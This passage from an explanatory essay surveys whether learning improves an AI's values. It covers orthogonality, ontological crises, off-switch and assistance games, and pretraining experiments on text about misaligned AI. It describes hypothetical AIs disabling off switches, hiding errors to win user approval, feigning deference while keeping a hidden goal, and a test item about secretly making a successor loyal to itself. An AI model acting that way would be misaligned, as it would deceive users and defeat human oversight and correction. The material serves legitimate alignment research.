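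A contributor to the discussion of *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's paper, raises Enoch's distinction but is unsure how relevant it is to Yudkowsky's proposal. It probably matters less there, because Yudkowsky presented the proposal as a way for programmers to avoid imposing their own morality on everyone else, not as a definition of goodness. He said its results might have no bearing on his own moral philosophy. Under his measure of distance, a verdict also has less authority when the person can't understand it. He thinks that among humans, nobody should go beyond what a friend would readily agree to.

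### Advisers for agents that aren't human

Each of these theories begins with someone's existing desires. Lonnie-Plus recommends clear fluids because Lonnie wants to feel better. If the agent in the earlier example that wanted to destroy a shipment had a counterpart with the same information, that counterpart would recommend a quicker way to find the shipment and a hotter fire to burn it.

Railton concedes something similar about people. Some might, because of how they are made, have an objective interest in things others find repulsive. He thinks it is better to call such desires morally bad than to pretend they couldn't be part of anyone's good. Full information therefore doesn't guarantee decency even in humans, let alone in a paperclip maximiser.

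Yudkowsky openly relies on the human starting point. When critics worry that most people are rotten, he replies that the standard they are judging by is in human minds, so an extrapolation can draw on it. If an agent had never had any trace of that standard, an extrapolation from its mind could not draw on it. Brandt's therapy has a similar limit. It can weaken an aversion that someone learned by association, but an AI's goals may not have arisen that way and may not respond to the same treatment.

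Smith's convergence claim is the exception, because it covers all rational agents, whatever desires they started with. But his evidence comes from arguments between humans, who share most of their emotions and have to live together. Railton likewise observes that people's desires tend to become more alike as their beliefs do. Neither observation shows whether human desires would converge with those of an alien or a trained AI.

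### Discovering moral facts

Moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong that don't depend on anyone's opinion, offers a way around the starting point. The argument runs:

1. There are moral facts.
2. A sufficiently capable and well-informed mind would discover them.
3. Any mind that discovered them would be motivated to act on them.
4. Therefore, a sufficiently capable and well-informed mind would act well.

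The orthogonality thesis conflicts with the third step. If a highly intelligent mind can have more or less any final goal, then it can know that torture is wrong and not care. The thesis is compatible with moral facts existing and with an AI discovering them.

Moral realists can reject the third step, as Railton does. He thinks moral facts consist of natural facts, and that people can learn about them as they learn about the rest of the world, by acting on their expectations and finding out where they were wrong. But he denies that reason compels everyone to care about morality regardless of their goals. He compares moral standards to standards of evidence, which people have good reason to follow because they serve important and widespread human ends, "though perhaps not universal" ones.

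Williams had a more general argument for doubting that knowledge could motivate on its own. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that the family's claim could be true regardless of what Owen wants only if he could reach a new motivation by reasoning correctly. But reasoning towards a motivation has to start from motives he already has, and none of Owen's lead to joining the army. Kant held instead that knowing something is right is enough by itself to give a person a reason to do it, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998) explains.

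A realist can reply that somebody who says "torture is wrong, but I don't care" hasn't fully understood what "wrong" means. This reply defends the third step but weakens the second. If understanding a moral fact requires being moved by it, skill at prediction and planning may not be enough to understand it. An AI could pass every ethics exam and predict exactly what would horrify people, yet still lack full understanding. Bostrom uses this point to defend orthogonality, arguing that even if moral facts necessarily motivate everyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be superb at choosing means and lack the faculty needed to grasp those facts.

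Moral knowledge would still improve an agent that already wanted to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be. Like the man with the petrol, such an agent has a goal, is mistaken about what would satisfy it, and changes what it does when it learns the truth.

*The Orthogonality Thesis Is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's complaint that anyone who accepts the practical version of the orthogonality thesis can't regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. But a teacher who shows a class what life was like on a slave ship relies on the children's capacity for pity, and orthogonality is compatible with education improving nearly everyone who has that capacity. Aaronson's objection works against the much stronger claim that learning and final goals never influence each other in practice.

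### Goals and beliefs that don't come apart

Several writers accept that an intelligent agent could have bad goals but doubt that goals and intelligence are as separate as people usually assume. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* distinguishes a weak form, that arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist, from a strong form, that pursuing a strange goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. It supports the strong form by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make lots of paperclips, so an agent that wanted them for their own sake shouldn't either.

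*Orthogonality Is Expensive* discusses the objection that a system able to pursue any goal equally well would take far too many resources to build. Real systems would give up some of that generality for efficiency, so their abilities and goals might be linked.

Jessica Taylor, in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, takes a position between strong orthogonality and its opposite, which she calls diagonality, the view that all agents' final goals converge as they become more intelligent. She thinks increasing intelligence tends to change an agent's values without making every agent's values the same. One of her reasons is that people who think hard about ethics tend to notice when they have treated similar cases differently, and adjust their values to treat them alike. Another is that human brains don't seem to have one part for beliefs and a separate part for values that reflection leaves untouched.

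She also argues that we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by behaviour alone. The delivery agent from the earlier example thinks the shipment is in the north with probability 0.6 and cares equally about delivering it from either depot. Another agent might think the two depots equally likely but care 1.5 times as much about a delivery from the north. Both value sending the truck north 1.5 times as highly as sending it south, since 0.6/0.4 = (0.5 × 1.5)/0.5. They will also react the same way to any tip of known reliability, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching where they send the truck. This is a problem for anyone trying to infer an AI's values, but it doesn't show that either agent's values change when it learns something.

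Taylor's argument from reflection is more relevant to whether values change. Its evidence comes from people, though, and those who spend years on moral philosophy may already have cared unusually about consistency. She guesses "very intuitively and roughly" that intelligence and values are only three degrees apart, which would be almost complete convergence, but she isn't sure what question she is answering with this number. She doesn't claim that the changes would be improvements, and she says explicitly that her thesis doesn't imply that superintelligent AIs would be morally good. If she is right, the capability claim is too simple, but the improvement claim gains little support. Wei Dai points out in reply that alignment is as important as ever as long as superintelligent systems can still end up with different values, and only some of those match ours or what ours should be.

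### Values learned together with knowledge

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that orthogonality fails for language models in particular. He traces values to evolution. An animal that spits out a bitter berry has an internal mechanism that rejects poison before it can kill the animal. Organisms have many such mechanisms, each of which rules out some bad options, and don't keep them in a separate store of values.

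He thinks language models acquire something similar from human writing, learning what is acceptable along with what is true. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" is likely to continue with "morally wrong", because people usually write that. If asked to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it wouldn't propose using human flesh as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

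Heylighen also argues that an agent with one rigid goal would be bad at achieving it. To remove every obstacle to paperclip production, it would have to consider an endless list of possible obstacles, such as rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, then every remedy for each one and every interaction between those remedies. No computer could finish the calculation. Humans and language models avoid this problem because their many implicit values direct them to what is relevant.

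His account helps explain why a model might pick up decent habits from reading, but it doesn't disprove orthogonality, which is a thesis about what is possible. A developer could train a model on different text or reward it for different conduct. He also overestimates how decent writing is when he says texts are highly unlikely to contain criminal plans. Crime novels and extremist forums contain many. Grok also produced antisemitic posts in July 2025 after its instructions changed.

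The argument about endless obstacles also proves less than he needs. A sense of what is relevant can serve a bad goal as well as a good one. A burglar, for example, doesn't consider sunspots before breaking into a house. An agent also doesn't have to find the best possible plan to do harm.

### An agent whose goal stops making sense

Learning can also affect an agent's goal by showing that the world doesn't contain the things the goal was about. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its goal is defined by how atoms move. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms at all, so the old definition no longer refers to anything. de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's model of what exists.

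De Blanc looks for a way to translate the agent's old goal into its new model. A designer could instead avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which don't change when its model does. De Blanc rejects this option because people want the agent to affect the world, and it might manipulate the signal instead.

His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. It needs a translation that gives, for each place in the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each place in the old one. The value of a new place is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

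U_new(s) = Σ_o φ(o | s) × U_old(o),

where φ(o | s) is the probability that new place s corresponds to old place o.

To find φ, de Blanc has a program search for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce, as closely as possible, the other's predictions about what the agent will see and where each move will take it. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the middle place almost evenly. The last column below shows the same translation applied to a different agent, which wanted to stand in the third of the four places from the left.

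| New place, from the left | Matching old place | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent that wanted the right end still wants it, which de Blanc thought the most intuitive result. The agent that wanted the third place now prefers the fourth. In the old model, the third place from the left was also the place next to the right end, and the translation keeps only the second description. Someone who had chosen the third place because a lamp hung there would be disappointed. The agent could not have worked out which description mattered from anything it learned about the corridor.

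De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. Taylor finds the existing solutions unsatisfying and doubts that a satisfactory one exists. If she is right, an agent that learns enough will sometimes have to decide what its goal means when the original goal doesn't settle the question. What it learns could then change its values without tending to make them kinder. For example, an AI told to keep people alive might learn to make perfect recordings of brains, which its original model of the world couldn't represent. Under some translations of "alive" into its new model, a recording would count as a living person, so the AI could meet its goal even if everyone had died.

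## An assistant that is uncertain what people want

A designer who can't write down everything a person cares about can instead give an AI the final goal of satisfying that person's preferences and let it find out what they are. Learning more about the person should usually make such an AI behave better. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition has a similar structure, but it concerns what humanity would want after a great deal of idealised reflection. Assistance games, the best-known design of this kind, concern what someone wants now, and researchers have worked out much of their mathematics.

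*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows what those are. The robot's goal is always to get the human what she wants. If it sees her make coffee every morning, it should learn that she wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

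In one of their examples, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. If the robot considers every value of θ equally likely, it should make 50 of each, because they are worth 50 in total, while the expected worth of 90 of one kind is 45. If it learns that θ is 0.9, it should make 90 paperclips, which are worth 81.

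The example also shows why the human might do something she wouldn't do alone. If θ is 0.52, she slightly prefers paperclips and, working alone, would make two of them. A robot that saw this would infer a preference for paperclips and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items but gains 3.2 on the robot's. Teaching and learning both increase the shared reward, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn even though neither was given that as a goal.

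### The off-switch game

Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to resist being switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that is uncertain about a person's preferences would also have a reason to resist. The robot has an action in mind and can take it immediately, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

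Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. The robot's expected results are:

- **Act immediately:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.
- **Switch off:** 0.
- **Ask a person who always judges correctly:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Asking adds 4 because the person stops the robot in exactly the cases where it would have done harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that letting a rational person decide is never worse than the robot's best alternative, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to Good's result about free information, because the person's decision tells the robot whether the action is worth taking.

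The robot cooperates only because whether it gets switched off depends on what the person wants. If lightning switched the robot off half the time instead, waiting would be worth 1, half the value of acting, so the robot would prefer to disable the switch.

People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e.

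This equals the value of acting when e is 0.4. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot does better by not asking.

More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p − e). A robot inclined to act should therefore ask only if e is less than 1 − p, that is, if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

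| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act | Ask someone who is never wrong | Ask someone who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A robot that is already certain what people want gains nothing by asking, and does worse by asking someone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds, for several models of human error, that a robot will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain what people want.

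Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't get a safe and useful robot just by making it as uncertain as possible, because a robot that exaggerates its uncertainty accomplishes less, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

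### What the answer changes

In the worked example, the person's answer changes the robot's estimate of the action's value from 2 to either 10 or −10. It doesn't change the robot's final goal of serving the person, which the designer gave it before it asked anything. An observer who saw only the robot's choices might still think its values had improved, because it would have done harm 40% of the time without asking and never does harm after asking someone who judges correctly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result depends on an AI already trying to optimise a human's utility, and that getting an AI to do that is a difficult open problem.

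An AI that does have such a goal can benefit greatly from learning about the person. Earlier researchers had solved only small assistance games, often with ten or fewer possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The human knows what house to build, and the assistant has to work it out from what the human does. A standard reinforcement-learning method mostly taught the assistant to do nothing, because misplaced blocks lost points. The paper's new method trained a network to predict the human's actions and the rewards, then used those predictions to plan.

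A simulated human working alone completed 70.8% of the house and placed or broke about 200 blocks. With the new assistant, the pair completed 79.8% and the human placed or broke only 158 blocks. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one case the assistant built the walls too high, but when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it inferred the right height and removed the rest. Assistance games are meant to produce this kind of improvement, although this assistant was learning about a house rather than about right and wrong.

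### When the goal is approval

Many current assistants learn from human ratings of their answers, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this training can encourage deception, because raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful answers. A system trained this way doesn't necessarily have approval as its final goal, but it is useful to work out what information would do for one that did.

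Suppose an assistant has made a mistake in a user's tax return. Admitting it earns 5 points of approval. Hiding it earns 10 if she doesn't check the return and −10 if she does, and the assistant considers these equally likely. Hiding the mistake therefore earns 0 on average, so the assistant admits it. Now suppose it finds out in advance whether she will check. It admits the mistake if she will and hides it if she won't. Its expected approval rises from 5 to 7.5, but the chance that she hears about the mistake falls from 1 to 0.5.

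As Good's theorem predicts, the information helped the assistant achieve its objective. It harmed the user because that objective was her approval rather than her welfare.

An AI that is uncertain what people want can learn more about them without coming to share their values. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that its designers believe is optimising human preferences, but which wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It doesn't know what that colour is, so it has a reason to ask people and accept their corrections, but learning more about them doesn't change its goal of making paperclips.

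*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a related result about agents that only maximise expected reward. In its model, switching off is worth 0, while some states that people consider catastrophic have a positive reward. An agent that understood this situation perfectly would still choose to cause a catastrophe rather than be switched off.

In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person prefers, not on her ratings. This removes the incentive to deceive her, provided the designers can specify such a reward. They could in Minecraft, because the training program had a plan of the correct house and could count the correct blocks. Nobody has a similar plan of a person's welfare, so designers would have to specify how her behaviour reveals what is good for her. If they treated a smile or a high rating as proof of her welfare, the assistant's goal would be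 to win her approval.

### Errors in the starting assumptions

An assistance game begins with a list of possible preferences, a probability for each, and assumptions about how people with those preferences behave. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error in this set-up can make an agent ignore its off switch. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the agent value the −50 outcome at +54.

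The faulty agent thinks the risky option is better whatever the person prefers, and it assumes that people give the wrong order less than 1% of the time. If the person tells it to stop, it can't find any preference that would make her order sensible, so it concludes that she has made a rare mistake. The disaster happens in 5% of games and reduces the average result by 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2, the game has a negative expected value even if the person judges perfectly and has an off switch. Learning more about her wouldn't help, because if the agent found out that she had the preference that makes the risky option disastrous, its estimate of that option's value would rise from 28 to 54.

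Carey then considers an agent that must shut down when told to, whatever it believes. The person can now order the safe option and shut the agent down if it disobeys, which gives an average result of 0.9. But the faulty agent will avoid the situations where the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down would make even a sound agent shut down unnecessarily. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly and that the agent has no incentive to remove, even if the rest of its design is wrong.

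The off switch can fail even if the programmer makes no mistake. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant called Rob, who is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it straight away is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answer is certain to be right. If her answer is wrong with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e. Rob therefore does better by booking without asking if her answer is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time.

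Rob still has no reason to avoid hearing Alice's opinion, as long as he doesn't have to follow it. Neth distinguishes learning Alice's opinion from deferring to it, which means giving up the option of acting against it. For example, one robot in the table is 95% sure its action is good. If someone who is wrong 10% of the time tells it not to act, it will still be about 68% sure, so it should listen to the objection and act anyway.

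Designers wanted an uncertain robot because they couldn't specify human preferences correctly. Neth argues that they now have to specify the robot's initial probabilities correctly, which is presumably just as hard. He adds that updating those probabilities exactly takes too much computation for realistic agents, and that an agent which suspects it might update wrongly sometimes has reason to refuse free information.

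*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) proposes a partial remedy. A person and a robot take turns building something from blocks, and the robot doesn't know which of two shapes the person wants. At one point, shape A needs a block at the side next, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A, so she puts a block at the side.

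A standard goal-inferring robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were alone. Someone who wanted A would always make this move, and someone who wanted B would make it half the time. If the robot's probability for A was b before the move, it is 2b/(1 + b) afterward. When b is below 1/3, the new probability is still below 1/2, so the robot builds B. Putting a block on top would also have led it to build B, so she had no way to correct the robot.

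Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot treats each move as a deliberate signal. If the person had wanted B, she could have made that clear by putting a block on top, so the robot infers that a block at the side means A. She can now get either shape, regardless of which one the robot initially thought was more likely. This works only for goals the robot already considers possible. The robot could also misread someone who wanted B but put a block at the side without thinking about what it would signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac know that other researchers worry about depending on how people behave, but argue that their robot gives people more control over the outcome.

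### An agent that has learned all it can

As the robot in the table becomes more confident, it gains less by asking. So an agent that keeps studying people may eventually stop deferring to them. MIRI, Yudkowsky's organisation, calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

The assistant may disable its off switch even before it has finished learning what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the agent in their model can learn about its goal only from the person's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide what to do. Suppose the person is wrong 10% of the time, and the robot that is 60% sure could learn the truth from her diary. Asking her is worth 5, but disabling the switch and reading the diary is worth 6.

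One reply is that an agent should stop deferring to a person once it has correctly learned her preferences, just as the car should ignore the toddler, because it would then serve her better than her corrections would. But people want an off switch largely in case the agent has learned the wrong thing. If its designers gave it a wrong account of how behaviour reveals preferences, more evidence could make it more confident in a mistake, and it would then dismiss their objections as errors.

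The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether designers can specify a learning process that ends with the right answer. If they can, deference matters less as the agent learns. Otherwise, the agent's uncertainty protects people only temporarily, although they might use that time to notice the problem and fix it.

An agent would always have something left to learn if people's preferences kept changing. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games with changing preferences, but assumes that every change is fixed before the game begins. This excludes a danger Neth mentions, that an assistant might change someone's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, for example by persuading them to want less.

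### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the AI does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, an AI has code for deleting a person's files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

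| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for permission, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan therefore has the AI sometimes act without asking her, even though they want exactly the same thing and neither makes mistakes.

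Garber and colleagues show that giving the human more information can make the AI defer to her less often. In a variant of their example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B.

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the AI to always wait and for her to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average result of 1. If she can see the whole number, the AI should run type A code without asking and wait only with type B, which she then blocks on version 1.0. This raises the average to 4/3.

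The AI waits less because she can infer from its waiting that the code is type B, and she now knows enough about her computer to use that fact. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the AI less information can make it defer less. Letting it send the person more messages can have the same effect if the messages are too limited to convey everything it knows. If it can tell her everything, always deferring is again one of the best plans. In the first example, a message saying which kind of code it had would let her run only the compatible combinations, for an average of 2.

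More information never lowers the average result in these games if the person and the AI both play as well as possible. But it can lower the average result if the person ignores what she could infer from the AI's waiting. The AI might then do better by keeping her less informed, even though it shares her goal.

If the payoffs include everything the person cares about, she has no reason to object when the AI defers less, since she gets a better result on average. But Garber and colleagues warn that such payoffs may leave out some of what people want. The payoffs in the tables depend on whether the files are gone and whether the computer crashes, but not on whether she minds an AI deleting her files without asking.

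## Language models trained with and without text about AI

In an assistance game, the designer gives the AI its goal before the game begins. A language model in pretraining has no settled goal yet, so its training text could affect both what it knows and the choices it later tends to make. Much writing about AI describes it going wrong, from novels about murderous computers to technical papers on why a machine might deceive its developers.

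Some researchers worry that a model trained on this material will learn that AIs behave badly, and then behave badly itself once a developer turns it into an AI assistant. Alex Turner called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a 2025 essay. Musk has a similar worry about stories in which machines destroy humanity. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises the same concern about AI agents, because the language models inside them get their expectations about AI from internet text.

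### Four models with different reading

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models that were as alike as possible except in the text about AI they were trained on. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Each was pretrained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then trained on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a stage called midtraining. The midtraining data included some multiple-choice questions to familiarise the models with the format of the test.

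One model was trained on ordinary, unfiltered text, and another on text from which a program had removed nearly everything about AI. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, written by other language models, which made up about 1% of their training text. One model's synthetic documents described AIs that took misaligned actions, such as deceiving their developers, when facing high-stakes decisions, while the other's described AIs that behaved well in similar situations.

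Tice and colleagues deliberately made their filter crude so that it would miss as little as possible. It removed any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word for an intelligent machine with a word such as "kills" or "dangerous". The removed documents made up 9.3% of the pretraining text, and Tice and colleagues replaced them with repeats of documents that had passed the filter. Some of the removed text had little to do with AI. For example, one podcast transcript was mostly an advertisement for a free networking course, but it included a remark about genocidal conflict with another intelligent species. Training a model only on text from before a historical date requires no such filter, but it excludes far more text.

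To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misaligned answers usually offer something on Bostrom's list of convergent goals, such as survival or resources.

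Claude based 2,671 of the questions on articles, essays and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the article questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind for every question. They included news stories, research papers and film summaries, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The textbook questions therefore test whether the effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover.

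The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any post-training.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the model choose the misaligned answer less often on both the article and the textbook questions. Adding text about aligned AI had a much larger effect, which was nearly as strong on the textbook questions as on the article ones. Adding text about misaligned AI made little difference on the article questions and none on the textbook ones.

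A model that guessed would score 50%, so the unfiltered model may have had only a weak preference for the aligned answers. Its choices also depended more on the order of the two answers than the other models' choices did. Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%.

A tendency to pick the first answer could account for only part of the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models. With most versions of the prompt, the models picked the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time. If the unfiltered model automatically picked the first answer to a fifth of the questions and otherwise behaved exactly like the filtered one, it would pick the first answer 60% of the time. It would pick the misaligned answer 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 31% ≈ 35% of the time, well below the unfiltered model's actual 45%.

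### How a description could become behaviour

The mechanism that Tice and colleagues propose doesn't require the model to want anything:

1. Training adjusts the network to predict sentences about what AIs do in certain situations.
2. The test begins by telling the model that it is an AI, and then describes a similar situation.
3. The model predicts what an AI would do there and gives that as its answer.

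Before post-training, the model's answer is closer to a prediction about AIs than to a decision. The prediction still matters because developers turn the same model into an assistant by training it to play the part of an AI.

The effect of telling the models that they were AIs fits this account. After post-training, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned answer to 35% of the article questions when given only instructions on how to answer, and to 41% when also told that it was an AI assistant. The filtered model's rate was 31% in both cases. But Llama-2 and two OLMo models, which Tice and colleagues tested for comparison, chose the misaligned answer less often when told the same thing. Their developers had trained them differently, and the word "assistant" may have prompted behavior they learned in that training.

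A vaguely favourable impression of AI doesn't seem to be enough. Tice and colleagues added public-domain novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, to the training data. The novels helped far less than the documents about high-stakes decisions. They suggest this is because most of the text in fiction is about plot and scenery. It may also be too hard for such a small model to generalise from a loyal travelling companion to an AI designing its successor.

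An experiment at Anthropic, described in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), gives the mechanism some independent support. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models which learned to cheat for reward in training also became misaligned in other ways. The other misalignment disappeared when the researchers added documents that broke the association between that kind of cheating and bad behaviour. Apparently, the models had been generalising from what cheating usually implies about a character, and the documents changed that implication.

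### After post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same post-training, using about two million sample conversations and more than a quarter of a million pairs of better and worse answers. They also trained extra versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only in midtraining, or only in a brief final stage before post-training. The next table gives results for the article questions. Its last column shows the results when the prompt described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

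| Model | Before post-training | After, with no description | After, "helpful, honest and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned text throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Misaligned text in midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Misaligned text in final stage only | 74% | 46% | 43% |
| Aligned text throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
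| Aligned text in midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned text in final stage only | 1% | 15% | 9% |

Post-training reduced the benefit of the aligned text but did not eliminate it. When the prompt had no description of the model, the rate of misaligned choices rose by 4 percentage points for the model trained on aligned text throughout, and by 14 to 18 points for the two trained on it only near the end. Tice and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between their safety examples, which dealt mainly with users who ask for dangerous or offensive material, and the test, which was about AIs that deceive people or seek power. The advantage of filtering shrank from 14 percentage points to 4 when the prompt had no description of the model, and to 6 when it described a helpful, honest and harmless one.

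Most surprisingly, the model that read misaligned text throughout its training ended up less misaligned than both the unfiltered model and the filtered one. Exposure to misaligned text can still do harm that remains after post-training, since the models that read it only near the end finished much more misaligned than the unfiltered model. They had also read much less of it, about 500 million tokens compared with 5.5 billion.

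Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may more easily correct a model exposed to bad behaviour early. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model's rate of misaligned choices fell sharply at the start of midtraining, before any post-training, while the proportion of misaligned text in its training data stayed the same. They found no obvious mistake in their set-up to explain the fall. They trained only one model of each kind, at about $35,000 each, so a second run might not give the same result.

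### Toxic text that made correction easier

The suggestion about early exposure comes from an experiment on offensive language. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model with about one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up 0% to 25% of the total. They trained each version twice from different random starting points and scored its output for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100.

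Without correction, the 4chan text made the models more toxic. On one set of prompts, the toxicity score was 41.4 for the model trained only on clean text and 49.5 for the model trained on data that was 10% 4chan text. Li and colleagues then used a technique called steering, in which they located the parts of the network whose activity best distinguished toxic text from harmless text, and shifted that activity away from toxicity while the model was writing.

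| Correction | Clean text only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Asking the model not to be toxic | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

After each of these corrections, the model trained on 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model. Strong steering lowered its toxicity to 2.6 but badly damaged its ability to predict ordinary text. Weak steering did little damage, and it still made this model less toxic than strong steering made the clean one. With steering, toxicity was lowest when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan. Models trained on a larger share were harder to correct, though still less toxic than the clean model.

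Li and colleagues think the reason is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has room to keep apart, so rare ones overlap with others. In a model trained on little toxic text, pushing internal activity away from toxicity also disturbs unrelated concepts. More examples give toxicity a more distinct representation, which makes it easier to suppress separately. Consistent with this explanation, simple classifiers detected toxic text slightly more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained on 4chan.

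This is the best experimental support for the intuition that a mind needs to know about evil to avoid it. But the toxic text improved the model only because researchers who disliked toxicity used the clearer concept it gave the model to suppress toxic output. Someone with other aims could presumably use the same concept to make the output more toxic.

### Filtering that removed knowledge

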